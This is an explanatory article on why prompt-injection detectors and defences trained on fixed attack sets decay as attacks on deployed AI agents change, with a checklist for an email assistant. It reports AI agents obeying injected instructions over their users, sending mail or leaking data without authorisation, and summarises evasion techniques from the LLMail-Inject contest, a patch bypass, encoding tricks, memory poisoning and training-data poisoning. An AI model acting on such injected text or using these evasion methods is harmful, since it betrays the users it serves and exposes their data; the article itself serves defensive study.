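# Why defences trained on fixed attack datasets fail as attacks on deployed AI agents change

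## Agents, attacks and what it means for attacks to change

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task for its user by calling tools, such as a mail client or a file search, and processing the results. Much of what the tools return comes from people other than the user, through incoming email, web pages, shared documents and other companies' software. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone who can write to one of these sources adds instructions in the hope that the agent will carry them out. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models.

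Developers build many defences from a collection of known attacks. They write rules based on it, train a classifier on it, or train the agent's own model to disregard similar attacks. Attacks keep changing after the defence ships and the collection is fixed. How much this matters depends on what changes, and describing that precisely requires some vocabulary and a little probability.

### How a stranger's text reaches the model

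An office email assistant, for example, might have tools to read mail, search files and send messages. When its user asks it to summarise the morning's supplier emails, the developer's program combines the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request into one prompt. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured command to fetch the emails. Ordinary code outside the model executes the command, appends the text of the emails to the prompt and runs the model again. The model may then make another tool call, perhaps to search for a contract that one of the emails mentions. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer for the user instead of a tool call.

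Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, describe the same loop with an added memory that carries material from one session to the next. They also point out that the loop affects security because an agent keeps filling its context window (the text the model processes at each step) with material whose authors nobody has checked, whereas a plain chatbot takes its input from a logged-in user.

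By that point the supplier's email is a run of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the same sequence as the developer's instructions and the user's request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries properly fix SQL injection by sending the database the command and the form's contents separately, so that it never executes the contents. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

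Developers can put delimiters around the email or label it as untrusted, which makes a successful injection harder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers such markers useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. According to the survey, the open research problem is to make the labels govern the model's behaviour, so that the assistant can use information from an email but nothing in the email can change its goals or permissions.

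*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) demonstrated indirect injection against Bing's GPT-4 chat and against code-completion tools. The EchoLeak vulnerability of 2025, which Liang and colleagues cite, affected a product very similar to the office assistant discussed here. A malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose the user's data without the user clicking on anything.

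### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injections and jailbreaks share some techniques but have different attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intent the attacker is working against. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user.

An employee would jailbreak the email assistant by wording a request so that it writes a phishing message its developer trained it to refuse. In an injection, a supplier's email would contain a passage that makes the assistant send the contracts folder to an outside address, and the employee would be the victim. An attacker can also combine the two by using jailbreak techniques in an injected instruction to get the model to make a privileged tool call it would otherwise refuse.

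A jailbreak detector looks for attempts to obtain things the developer has ruled out for everyone, while an injection detector has to assess actions that are part of the assistant's ordinary work, such as sending an email or opening a file. Research on how attacks change over time has relied heavily on jailbreak data, and some of its assumptions fit injections poorly.

### What a fixed attack set leaves behind in a defence

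A detector is a rule, classifier or model that labels content as attack or benign. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items it flags, and its miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of attacks it lets through. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. ASR can differ from the miss rate because an attack that gets past the detector still fails if the model does not act on it.

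*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models had the same ASR but very different detection rates. The models were given 4,300 emails containing injections that people had written for a public contest, and were told to summarise each email and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent a message on an attacker's behalf, so both had an ASR of zero. Llama-3.3-70B flagged 89.8% of the injections, while SecAlign, a version of Llama with extra training to resist injection, flagged 54.6%. A company that tracked only ASR would rate the two models equally, although SecAlign would give its security staff far fewer reports to work from.

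"Trained on a fixed attack set" means something slightly different for each kind of defence.

A signature list is a set of hand-written text patterns based on known attacks, such as the stock phrase that tells a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Liang and colleagues note that such filters run in under a millisecond and need no model call. However, they catch only text that matches a listed pattern, and David C warns against relying on them because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

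A classifier, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, is a model that developers train on labelled examples of attacks and benign text so that it can score new text. It learns statistical patterns from the attack set, so it can catch a rewording that resembles the training examples. Developers have to test how close that resemblance must be, because they cannot determine it by inspecting the weights the way they can read a list of patterns.

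With a fine-tuned model there may be no separate detector at all. The developers continue training the agent's own model on examples of attacks, so that it carries on with the user's task when it meets one. SecAlign does this by preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. The bet, as Nasr and colleagues describe it, is that training on a diverse set of attacks will protect against attacks outside the set. (Theirs is also the paper that broke twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one.)

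Even a large or recent collection of attacks is fixed if nobody revises it in response to the defence. Liang and colleagues call an attack "emerging" if it is missing from the initial attack corpus, was not used to write or check the original defences, and matches none of the existing signatures. By this definition, whether an attack is new depends on the defence it is used against, so an injection that one company has blocked for a year can be new to another company.

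### Three changes in what arrives

Let $x$ be a piece of content that reaches the agent, and let $y$ be its label, 1 for an attack and 0 for benign. At time $t$ the pairs come from a distribution $P_t(x, y)$, which factors in two ways:

$$P_t(x,y) = P_t(y)\,P_t(x \mid y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x)$$

The developers train on data from $P_0$ and deploy into $P_t$. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of Android malware classifiers, uses "concept drift" for the gap between the two distributions and "time decay" for the resulting loss of performance. The factors in the equation can change separately, and they reduce performance in different ways.

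**The share of attacks, $P(y)$.** Suppose the assistant processes 100,000 emails in a month, 100 of them attacks, and the detector catches 90% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. It raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real. If a campaign begins and 1,000 of the 100,000 emails are attacks, the same detector raises 900 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so nearly half are real. The miss rate and FPR are unchanged, but an alarm is now much more likely to be real, and the number of attacks that get through rises from 10 a month to 100.

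This also distorts published scores. Pendlebury and colleagues trained the MaMaDroid classifier on a collection that was 90% malware, then varied the share of malware in the test data. They measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The score was 0.30 when malware made up 10% of the test apps and 0.96 when it made up 90%. They estimated that the realistic share for Android is about 10%.

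**The distribution of content, $P(x)$, can change.** Attackers switch language, hide text in a new file format or stop using the stock phrases. Benign mail also changes, for example when a supplier starts sending automated notices full of commands to "confirm" and "forward". A change in the attacks, $P(x \mid y=1)$, changes the miss rate, and a change in benign mail, $P(x \mid y=0)$, changes the FPR. It is hard to tell which has happened from unlabelled mail alone, because $P(x)$ also shifts when the same attacks make up a larger share of the mail.

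**Whether the same text counts as an attack, $P(y \mid x)$,** can change with what the user has asked the assistant to do. Suppose an email contains the sentence "forward the invoice to this address". On Monday, the user has told the assistant to handle supplier invoices and forward them wherever the supplier asks, so forwarding the invoice is part of the job. On Tuesday, the user has asked only for a summary of the inbox. If the assistant obeys the same sentence then, it sends a company document to a stranger at the stranger's request.

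It helps to write down where this instability comes from. Let $q$ be what the user asked for. Then

$$P_t(y \mid x) = \sum_q P(y \mid x, q)\,P_t(q \mid x)$$

Even if the rule for judging an email *given* the request never changes, $P_t(y \mid x)$ changes when users start delegating different jobs, so a detector that receives only the email can become less accurate. Recent work takes the request into account. *ARGUS* (2026) represents the agent's correct next action as a function $\pi(q, C_t)$ of the request and everything the agent has taken in so far, and counts an attack as successful when injected content leads to an action that is not equivalent for the task. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes a detector that measures how much a suspect sentence changes a numerical representation of the request and the surrounding text, as a sign of whether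 the sentence belongs there.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the point directly on an email assistant with a tool for sending mail. They generated 4,200 pairs of businesslike emails. The two emails in each pair differ in a single clause, and only one of them claims that somebody has already authorised the assistant to act. They ran the emails under two kinds of user request, one that asked the assistant only to read and summarise and one that asked it to reply. For the same email, the assistant is therefore right to send mail only if the user asked for replies.

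Llama-3.3-70B sent the message in over 97% of cases when the user had authorised it. When the user had not, it still sent the message in 49.8% of cases with the neutral email and 54.0% with the one claiming authority. SecAlign did worse despite its extra training against injection, sending the message in 85.1% and 88.2% of these cases, respectively. The paper suggests that this training may have taught the model to suppress reactions to the typical wording of an attack, which these emails do not contain.

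They also gave the emails, without the user's request, to two versions of Prompt Guard and measured how well each version's scores separated the emails claiming authority from the neutral ones. The AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. These results are weaker evidence about $P(y \mid x)$ than they look. The two kinds of email differ in their text, so a classifier trained on clauses of that sort could perhaps learn to separate them, and the failure may owe as much to a change in $P(x)$ as to anything else. The experiment's design is stronger evidence, because even a classifier that reads the email perfectly cannot find the user's request in it. The experiment does not measure how fast requests change in a working office.

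Giving the detector the user's request fixes only part of the problem, because whether an email's request is legitimate can depend on facts the agent cannot see. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The assistant should probably act on the email if the approval is real, but the email is an attack if the approval is invented. They argue informally from this example that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. The argument assumes that the agent cannot check the claim. An assistant that can look up approvals in the finance system can better tell real approvals from invented ones.

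Work on chat jailbreaks mostly avoids this difficulty by assuming that a given prompt's label never changes. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which found that a fixed detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, lets $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ change but holds $P(y \mid x)$ fixed. This is reasonable for a chatbot, because a prompt built to extract instructions for malware is a jailbreak whoever types it and whenever they do so. The invoice example makes the assumption doubtful for an agent, and a measurement that relies on it leaves out one way an agent's detector can become outdated.

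### Ordinary drift and adversarial drift

The three changes describe what shifts but not why, and the cause matters at least as much to a defender. Some drift would happen even without the defence. For example, the company might take on suppliers in another country, users might hand over more jobs to the assistant, or a phishing template might go out of fashion. The rest happens *because* of the defence. When an attacker's email fails, the attacker changes it and sends the new version. In the notation above, $P_{t+1}(x \mid y=1)$ then depends on the detector that was running at time $t$.

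The classic treatment of changing attacks comes from spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that learning methods built for concept drift allow the data to change over time but "do not allow this change to be a function of the classifier itself". They modelled filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with costs and gains.

The filter was naive Bayes, then the standard choice. It gives each word in an email a score, the logarithm of how many times more likely the word is to appear in spam than in legitimate mail, and flags the email if the scores add up to more than a threshold. Words typical of legitimate mail have negative scores, so a spammer who knows the scores can keep appending the most negative words until the total drops below the threshold. Each added word reduces the spammer's gain from getting through, so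 the spammer alters an email only if some gain would remain. In the experiments, this limited the spammer to 20 added words.

The test collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. With the lowest of three penalties for false alarms, the plain filter missed 94 spam messages. Once the simulated spammer could add words, the plain filter missed all 481, while a filter that took the spammer's best strategy into account missed 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the plain filter missed 408 and the second filter missed 164.

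The same paper includes a rough test of ordinary drift. Dalvi and colleagues trained a filter on the linguistics list and tested it on an unrelated collection of emails about conferences and jobs. It performed only marginally worse than when trained on that second collection. This change of mail, which had nothing to do with the filter, did little harm, whereas up to twenty well-chosen words per message ruined the filter's performance.

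The adversary-aware filter did well in a simulation where each player knew the other's costs and the filter knew which kinds of alteration the spammer could make. Someone defending an email assistant doesn't know every alteration an attacker could make. The word-adding game also never settled, even after many rounds. Words that the spammer overused became signs of spam, the spammer dropped them, they stopped being signs of spam, and the filter's performance swung back and forth.

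Some network intrusion detection methods need no attack set. They learn a profile of normal traffic and flag whatever deviates from it, a popular research strategy that Sommer and Paxson (2010) examine in *Outside the Closed World*. Because no attack has to appear in the training data, a new attack is in principle no harder to catch than an old one. But the method depends entirely on its profile of normal traffic, so ordinary changes in that traffic cause false alarms. Since nearly all traffic is benign, even a low FPR can produce far more false alarms than real ones, as in the arithmetic for the email assistant.

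The longest records of classifiers getting worse over years come from Android malware. Pendlebury and colleagues took 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 and compared two ways of testing a classifier. The usual way, cross-validation, shuffles all the apps before splitting them into training and test data. The classifier therefore trains on some apps that are newer than those it is tested on, and its training data probably include a relative of every malware family in the test. The realistic way is to train on apps from 2014 and test on apps from 2015 and 2016. DREBIN, a well-known classifier, had an F1 score of 0.91 under cross-validation and 0.58 under the realistic test. MaMaDroid's score fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

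*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) extended the record to over a million apps from 2013 to 2025. Its best classifier on current data was trained on apps from 2013 and 2014. It missed 1.7% of malware from held-out months of those years, 50.5% from 2016 and 2017, and 64.1% from 2018 to 2025. These figures are averages over years that differ widely. False alarms fell over the same period, from 2.7% to 1.3% of benign apps, so an operator who judged the classifier by complaints about blocked apps would have had no hint that anything was wrong. *McNdroid* (2026), a newer benchmark that also spans twelve years, still finds that detectors get worse as malware evolves, and that this evolution also causes problems for methods of adapting them.

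This evidence does not separate ordinary drift from adversarial drift. Haque and colleagues name both among the causes: Android's programming interfaces and developers' habits changed, and malware authors disguised their code to avoid detection. The jailbreak evidence has a similar limit, because Piet and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know about the detector or does not write prompts to get round it. The attackers in their 2023 data were adapting to the chat models' safety training, so the study measured how a detector decays when attackers are not targeting it.

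The rate at which malware detectors decay is a poor guide to how fast defences for agents will decay. A malware author has to produce an app that still installs and runs, while someone attacking the email assistant only has to rewrite a paragraph and send it again. In the terms of the spam game, each alteration takes less effort, and the attacker may also get useful feedback. Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the agent, knows what inputs its tools accept, and can watch its public outputs and tool calls to refine the next attempt.

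## Listing what changes after an agent is deployed

An operator can draw up the list from the agent's configuration. For each of the email assistant's tools, the operator writes down what text the tool returns, who outside the company can add to that text, and what the assistant could do next with its other tools. The list also includes tool descriptions and anything the assistant stores between sessions.

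Some of the entries will be places other than an inbox where strangers can write text that the agent reads. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) gives several examples from a white paper by the vendor Noma Security. In ForcedLeak, the instructions arrived in a sales enquiry submitted through a public web form. Salesforce stored the enquiry as a customer record, and its Agentforce assistant later processed it. In ContextCrush, the instructions were in a library of programming documentation, and in DockerDash they were in the metadata of a software image. These cases show where strangers can write but not how often anyone tries, because the article names no organisation that lost data in any of them.

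The operator then asks what could change each entry, and how soon. Attackers respond to the defence, working attacks spread to other people, the agent gains tools and memory, the developer replaces the model, and users give the agent new kinds of work. These changes can take anywhere from hours to months.

### Attackers respond to the defence

In May 2026 the security firm LayerX disclosed ClaudeBleed, a flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome that let other extensions give Claude orders. Anthropic released a patch that made the extension ask permission before sensitive actions. According to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, LayerX's researchers bypassed the patch within three hours by forcing the extension into the mode where it acts without asking.

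Anthropic also limited outside callers to a fixed set of tasks, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that a gap was still open eight versions later. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, the extension waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but never checks that the click is real. Researchers at Manifold Security showed that another extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* notes that the patch changed what callers could ask for without changing who could make requests. A detector that looks for suspicious text would not help much, because Anthropic wrote the task. These findings all came from researchers, and Hexnode (2026) found no public report of real-world exploitation as of 16 July.

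The flaw in Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail, is closer to the problem of a fixed attack set. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs first sent an email with a hidden instruction, which Manus identified as malicious. They then tried other approaches, including Base64, a very common encoding. An obscure way of writing JavaScript, rarely used in modern software, finally worked. Manus decoded the text and in doing so ran the researchers' harmless test code on its server. It warned the user only after the code had run. The developers have since fixed the flaw, but it is unclear how many other rare encodings would have worked.

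### LLMail-Inject, a record of people adapting

These cases show that a defence can fail quickly, but not how many attempts failed first. A public contest offers much better data on that. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) simulated an email assistant and invited people to attack it by emailing it. The simulated user only asked for summaries of the mail or answers to questions about it. To succeed, an attacker's email had to reach the model, get past the detector and make the assistant use its email tool to send specified text to a specified address.

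There were four levels. In the first, the assistant summarised two emails, and in the second, ten. In the third, a search chose the ten emails most relevant to the user's question, so the attacker also had to write something the search would pick up. The fourth worked like the third, except that the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. The organisers ran each level on two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, with five defences:

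- Spotlighting puts markers around the emails and between their words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text.
- Prompt Shield is Microsoft's commercial text classifier.
- TaskTracker compares the model's internal activations before and after it processes the emails, to detect a departure from the user's task.
- An LLM judge is a second model with a prompt that tells it to flag injections.
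- The last defence combined all of these.

Contestants knew from public papers how each defence worked, and they knew how each level retrieved its emails. They did not know the system prompt, the exact markers or the name of the sending tool, and they never saw the assistant's reply. After each attempt they learned which stages their email had passed, and they could fail without penalty. A real attacker gets less feedback when targeting a stranger's mailbox, but anyone who can buy the same product can get much of that feedback by testing attacks on their own copy.

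The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 attempts from 292 teams. About 3,000 of them, under 1%, succeeded completely. The detectors helped keep that rate low, catching 34,000 of the roughly 41,000 attempts that triggered the tool. Attempts that got past the detectors were also less likely to trigger the tool. Only 4% of them did, compared with about 19% of those that a detector flagged.

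The defences differed widely. The table gives Abdelnabi and colleagues' figures for the share of teams that eventually beat each defence (on the fourth level, with GPT-4o-mini), the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success, and the share of genuine business emails from the Enron archive that each defence wrongly flagged.

| Defence | Teams that beat it | Attempts before first success | Benign emails flagged |
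|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not given | not a detector |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 44% | 159 | 4.0% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All together | 17% | not given | 10.0% |

Teams varied enormously around the averages in the third column, which exclude teams that gave up. A program could also make 506 attempts with little effort. One of the winning teams had a language model write variations on an email that already worked, and reported a new success for every 10 to 15 variants. Combining all the defences also causes false alarms, as the last column shows. With nearly 100,000 benign emails a month, as in the earlier example, the combined defence would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

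For the second phase, in March and April 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences. They updated Prompt Shield, gave TaskTracker newer models, and rewrote the judge's prompt using attacks it had missed. They also stripped out the special markers that separate turns in a conversation, and blocked successful first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them. Another 110 teams joined, and the phase brought 90,916 attempts. None beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. Because the organisers made all these changes together, an operator cannot tell from the result which ones to adopt.

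Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the original detectors on attacks from both phases, using only attacks that had triggered the tool. The first-phase version of Prompt Shield caught 60.4% of the first phase's attacks but only 42.5% of those from the second phase, a few months later. The original TaskTracker's catch rate rose from 76.1% to 89.6%. A plausible explanation is that contestants had changed the wording of their attacks, which is all a text classifier like Prompt Shield examines, but the attacks still had to pull the model away from its task, which is what TaskTracker detects. The comparison is imperfect because the second phase used only the first two levels and many of the contestants were new.

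The paper doesn't count techniques month by month, but its labels show a clear shift towards emails that look like ordinary business. A model labelled the attempts that had not triggered the tool. It marked 17% of them in the first phase and 43% in the second as addressed to a human reader and only possibly aimed at the assistant. The winners' accounts fit this shift. In the first phase, top teams relied on fake turn markers, which made the model process part of the email as a new request from the user. When the organisers stripped those markers out, teams in the second phase made up similar-looking tags, misspelt the telltale words, or presented the forbidden action as one more step in writing the summary. One first-phase team got round Spotlighting's markers, which replace spaces, by switching to languages that don't use spaces.

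### Working attacks spread

Most attackers won't do what the contest's winners did, and they don't need to, because they can reuse published attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues published 208,095 distinct prompts from the contest, with the stated aim of helping defenders, and found that attacks on email assistants can also work against agents that don't handle email. Without further tuning, the emails succeeded 37% of the time against a simple coding agent running on GPT-4o, compared with 58% in the original email setting. After a language model rewrote them for other goals, they got GPT-4o to upload a file in 28% of cases and delete calendar entries in 45%.

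There is less evidence that criminals are trading such material. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reports that they are developing tools for these attacks, which is better evidence of intent than of results. Jailbreaks are better documented, because researchers tracked the rise and fall of individual ones through 2023. Automated search now also produces new attacks without anyone sharing them on a forum.

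An operator therefore cannot assume that a technique will stay rare because it was hard to discover. So a published write-up counts as a change on the list, even when nobody has yet tried the technique on the company's own assistant.

### The agent gains tools, connectors and skills

EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how a new connection can expose an agent to attack. A hostile email is harmless to a chatbot that cannot open anyone's mail. It worked against Copilot because Copilot could draw on a stranger's email and the user's private data in the same session. Microsoft listed the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. The entry records a weakness in a live product but does not show that anyone was harmed.

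Most agents now get new abilities through connectors. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an outside server offer an agent tools, with text descriptions that the model processes. Whoever runs the server can change the tools and their descriptions. The vendor PromptArmor, which offers to track such changes for its customers, found that connectors change rapidly after a company has approved them, and rarely with notice. This is one of the four July 2026 findings that Constantin groups together. ThreatCluster's *AI Connectors Expand Security Risks for Enterprises* (2026) reports that, in PromptArmor's research, 37% of 2,517 connectors changed over six weeks and 1,686 new tools appeared. The Dropbox connector went from 8 tools to 24, some of which can destroy data.

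Suppose the email assistant has five connectors, and each independently has a 37% chance of changing in six weeks. The chance that at least one changes is $1 - 0.63^5$, or about 90%. The assumption is crude, since popular connectors may well change more often than obscure ones, but an annual security review is clearly too infrequent.

The change is also deliberate, so better maintenance would not prevent it. AWS's *Amazon Quick adds new tool settings and Model Context Protocol (MCP) sync* (2026) announces automatic updating as a feature, so that users always have the latest tools and descriptions. The same release lets administrators turn off individual tools or require consent for them. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a comparable setting for when a connected app adds an action. PromptArmor lists the choices as allowing all new actions, only those that read data, or none.

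Skills, the other common add-on, are sets of written instructions that the agent loads into its context, sometimes with code. According to Snyk, a security vendor, a skill inherits all of the agent's permissions, and scanners that look for malicious code miss attacks written in plain language. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of two skill catalogues, confirmed 76 malicious skills in a historical copy of one of them, some of which installed malware or stole data. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found attackers cloning harmless skills and later adding code that stole credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, though downloads are a poor measure of how many people lost anything.

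A survey by another vendor, Ox Security, suggests that approving a clean version and then watching for changes catches only a minority of cases. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, from two ordinary code libraries (npm and PyPI), MCP servers and agent skills. Among the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (instructions planted in a tool's description), and 16% ran code on installation. For skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. Ox could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, and 67% of the MCP servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where outsiders can't check the code.

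According to Infosecurity Magazine, 82% were already malicious in the first version Ox observed, but the magazine does not say what this is a percentage of. It is most likely the flagged MCP servers, since it can hardly be all MCP servers. If so, comparing each new version with the first could expose at most 18% of the flagged servers, because the first version of the rest was already malicious.

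The 82% figure has two limitations. Ox may have first observed a server after its first release, so some of these servers may have started out clean. The figure also counts servers rather than users, and a skill that turns bad after a million people have installed it can do more harm than a hundred bad servers that nobody connects to. Operators need to inspect a component before installing it, as the survey suggests, and monitor it afterwards.

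How easily a component can change after deployment also depends on how the company installs it. Help Net Security notes that skills are usually static files that somebody has to update by hand, which gives some protection against someone replacing them later, but an MCP server set to the latest version can fetch new code every time the agent loads.

### Memory

An assistant's long-term memory changes through normal use, which can include reading emails from strangers. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* explains that an attacker can plant a false fact or instruction once, and the assistant may act on it weeks later in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with.

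TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example from the security company Forcepoint. A document contains hidden text that recommends a travel company for urgent changes, and the assistant stores this as a fact about how the organisation arranges travel. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the attacker's company. The hidden text contains no command, and the document may be gone long before the assistant makes the recommendation.

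In *Trojan Hippo*, Das, Piet and colleagues (2026) built a memory attack that steals data. One crafted email leaves an entry in memory that stays dormant until the user brings up a sensitive subject. The memory attack among the four from July 2026 also starts with an email, according to Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026). Callahan's *MemGhost Attack Turns Agent Memory Into a Permanent Backdoor* reports an 87.5% success rate for MemGhost, a technique from the same month that plants an instruction, conceals it and later carries it out. Attacks can also use routes other than email. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which text gets written into an agent's memory, and nine structural weaknesses that let attackers exploit them.

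These are all demonstrations, and David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia told IT Pro that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly. But Automation Switch reports that Microsoft observed attempts using 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, over 60 days in early 2026. That figure does not measure how many assistants stored the prompts.

Neither Microsoft's count nor the catalogue surveys measure the public web. A scanner can check every skill in a catalogue, but most of what reaches an email assistant is private, and a web page can show people and agents different text. An operator who wants to know what share of an assistant's mail contains attacks has to estimate it from that mail.

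Memory also makes the usual tests less informative, because they start each attempt with an empty memory. Such a test cannot detect an entry planted last month, so Kasabji thinks testers learn very little from a single session about an assistant that has been in use for weeks.

### The developer replaces the model

Changing the assistant's model can change its weaknesses even if the incoming emails stay the same. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the contest emails on models that had not taken part. GPT-4o followed the emails' instructions in 58% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47% and GPT-5, with a high reasoning setting, in 23%. SecAlign did so in 32%, although its rate is under 5% on older benchmarks that use a few fixed templates. The set-up also matters, since SecAlign sent nothing in the test described earlier, where its instructions also told it to flag suspicious emails. The researchers then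 had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a summary of the contest's techniques. These succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% of the time against GPT-5.2.

The models differ in size, training and much else, so the numbers do not isolate a cause. Even so, nobody can assume that an ASR measured on one model will hold for its successor. The type of attack that works may change too. In the contest, direct instructions worked on Phi-3, while attacks on GPT-4o-mini needed a pretext that seemed to fit the user's task. A company that tuned its filter while running Phi-3 would have tuned it to the wrong attacks for GPT-4o-mini.

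The same applies to the model inside a detector. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replaced Phi-3 with Phi-4 in TaskTracker, TaskTracker caught 88% of first-phase attacks, up from 76%, but its false alarm rate on the Enron emails rose from 4.0% to 5.7%.

Further training adds another risk. In the remaining study of the four from July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues showed that fewer than ten malicious training examples can make a model write vulnerable code on new tasks while appearing to work normally, Vedomosti reports. If a company fine-tunes its assistant on its own mail, the list should include anyone who can get text into that training data.

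### Users delegate new and vaguer tasks

The fifth cause is the hardest to measure, and LLMail-Inject excludes it by design. The simulated user never asked the assistant to send anything, so every message it sent counted as an attack. In an office, a user who types "deal with my inbox" has authorised the assistant to send some messages without saying which. Such a request would make it especially hard to tell whether the contest's ordinary-looking emails, which became more common in the second phase, were attacks.

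The access people give agents is easier to measure than the tasks they request. TechRadar's article on Manus cites a 2026 survey by the security company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to web browsers, 29% to cloud storage and 20% to financial accounts. The survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show how fast delegation grows, and it covers consumers rather than offices.

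Users also delegate authority through settings. In the Claude for Chrome case, the forged click brought up an approval box if the extension was in its default mode. With "Act without asking" switched on, the same click ran without approval, as The Hacker News reports. Changing that one setting turned a nuisance into a data leak, but a log of incoming attacks would have looked the same.

### The list for the email assistant

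Connectors change every few weeks, so a company can't run a full security test after every change. A workable rule is to run one when a change gives strangers a new place to write text the assistant reads or gives the assistant a new way to act, and to just replay known attacks automatically when only wording has changed. When the underlying model changes, every row below should be tested. Some of the entry points listed come from demonstrations at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Zenity's researchers took over browser agents there through calendar invitations, emails and social media posts.

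| Entry point | Who can write to it | What would change it | Change that should trigger a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email and attachments | Anyone who has the address | New disguises, encodings and languages; new kinds of supplier mail | A published technique that the current tests lack; a new file type the assistant can open |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who can send one | Attackers move here when email gets harder | The assistant gains access to the calendar |
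| Shared documents | Colleagues, and outsiders with editing rights | New shares and wider permissions | A folder that outsiders can edit becomes searchable |
| Web pages and posts | Site owners, advertisers, commenters | Pages change at any time, without notice | The assistant gains a browser or starts following links |
| Customer records | Anyone who fills in the public form | New forms and fields | The assistant gains a tool that retrieves these records |
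| Connector descriptions and results | The server's publisher, and anyone who can write to the connected service | New tools, rewritten descriptions, a new owner | A new connector; any new tool that sends, writes or deletes |
| Skills | The publisher, or whoever takes over the publisher's account | New versions and clones | Every installation and every update |
| Long-term memory | Anyone whose text the assistant has processed | Entries build up with use | A new route into memory; also a regular test on a copy with months of real entries |
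| The user's request and approval settings | The user; in a browser, perhaps another extension | Vaguer requests, fewer approvals | A new type of task; a user or administrator turns approvals off |

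## Training a defence on known attacks, and where it stops working

A company defending the email assistant usually starts with a sample of ordinary mail and attacks that other people have found, such as the published contest emails. It can use these to write signatures, train a classifier, or further train the agent's own model. Each of these defences can fail on an attack that looks different from the examples, even if the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Attackers who study the defence can succeed much more often.

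### Signatures

To make a signature, an analyst finds wording that recurs in attacks but rarely appears in ordinary mail, then writes a pattern that matches it. The pattern normally ignores capitalisation and extra spaces, so trivial changes don't defeat it. The analyst then runs it over genuine mail and narrows it if it matches too much. For example, a pattern that matches "disregard" near "instructions" would catch a common type of injection, but also a supplier's email asking customers to disregard last week's delivery instructions.

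Some filters compare meanings instead of words. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. These filters flag a prompt if its embedding is close to that of a known attack, so they can catch a paraphrased attack whose wording matches no pattern.

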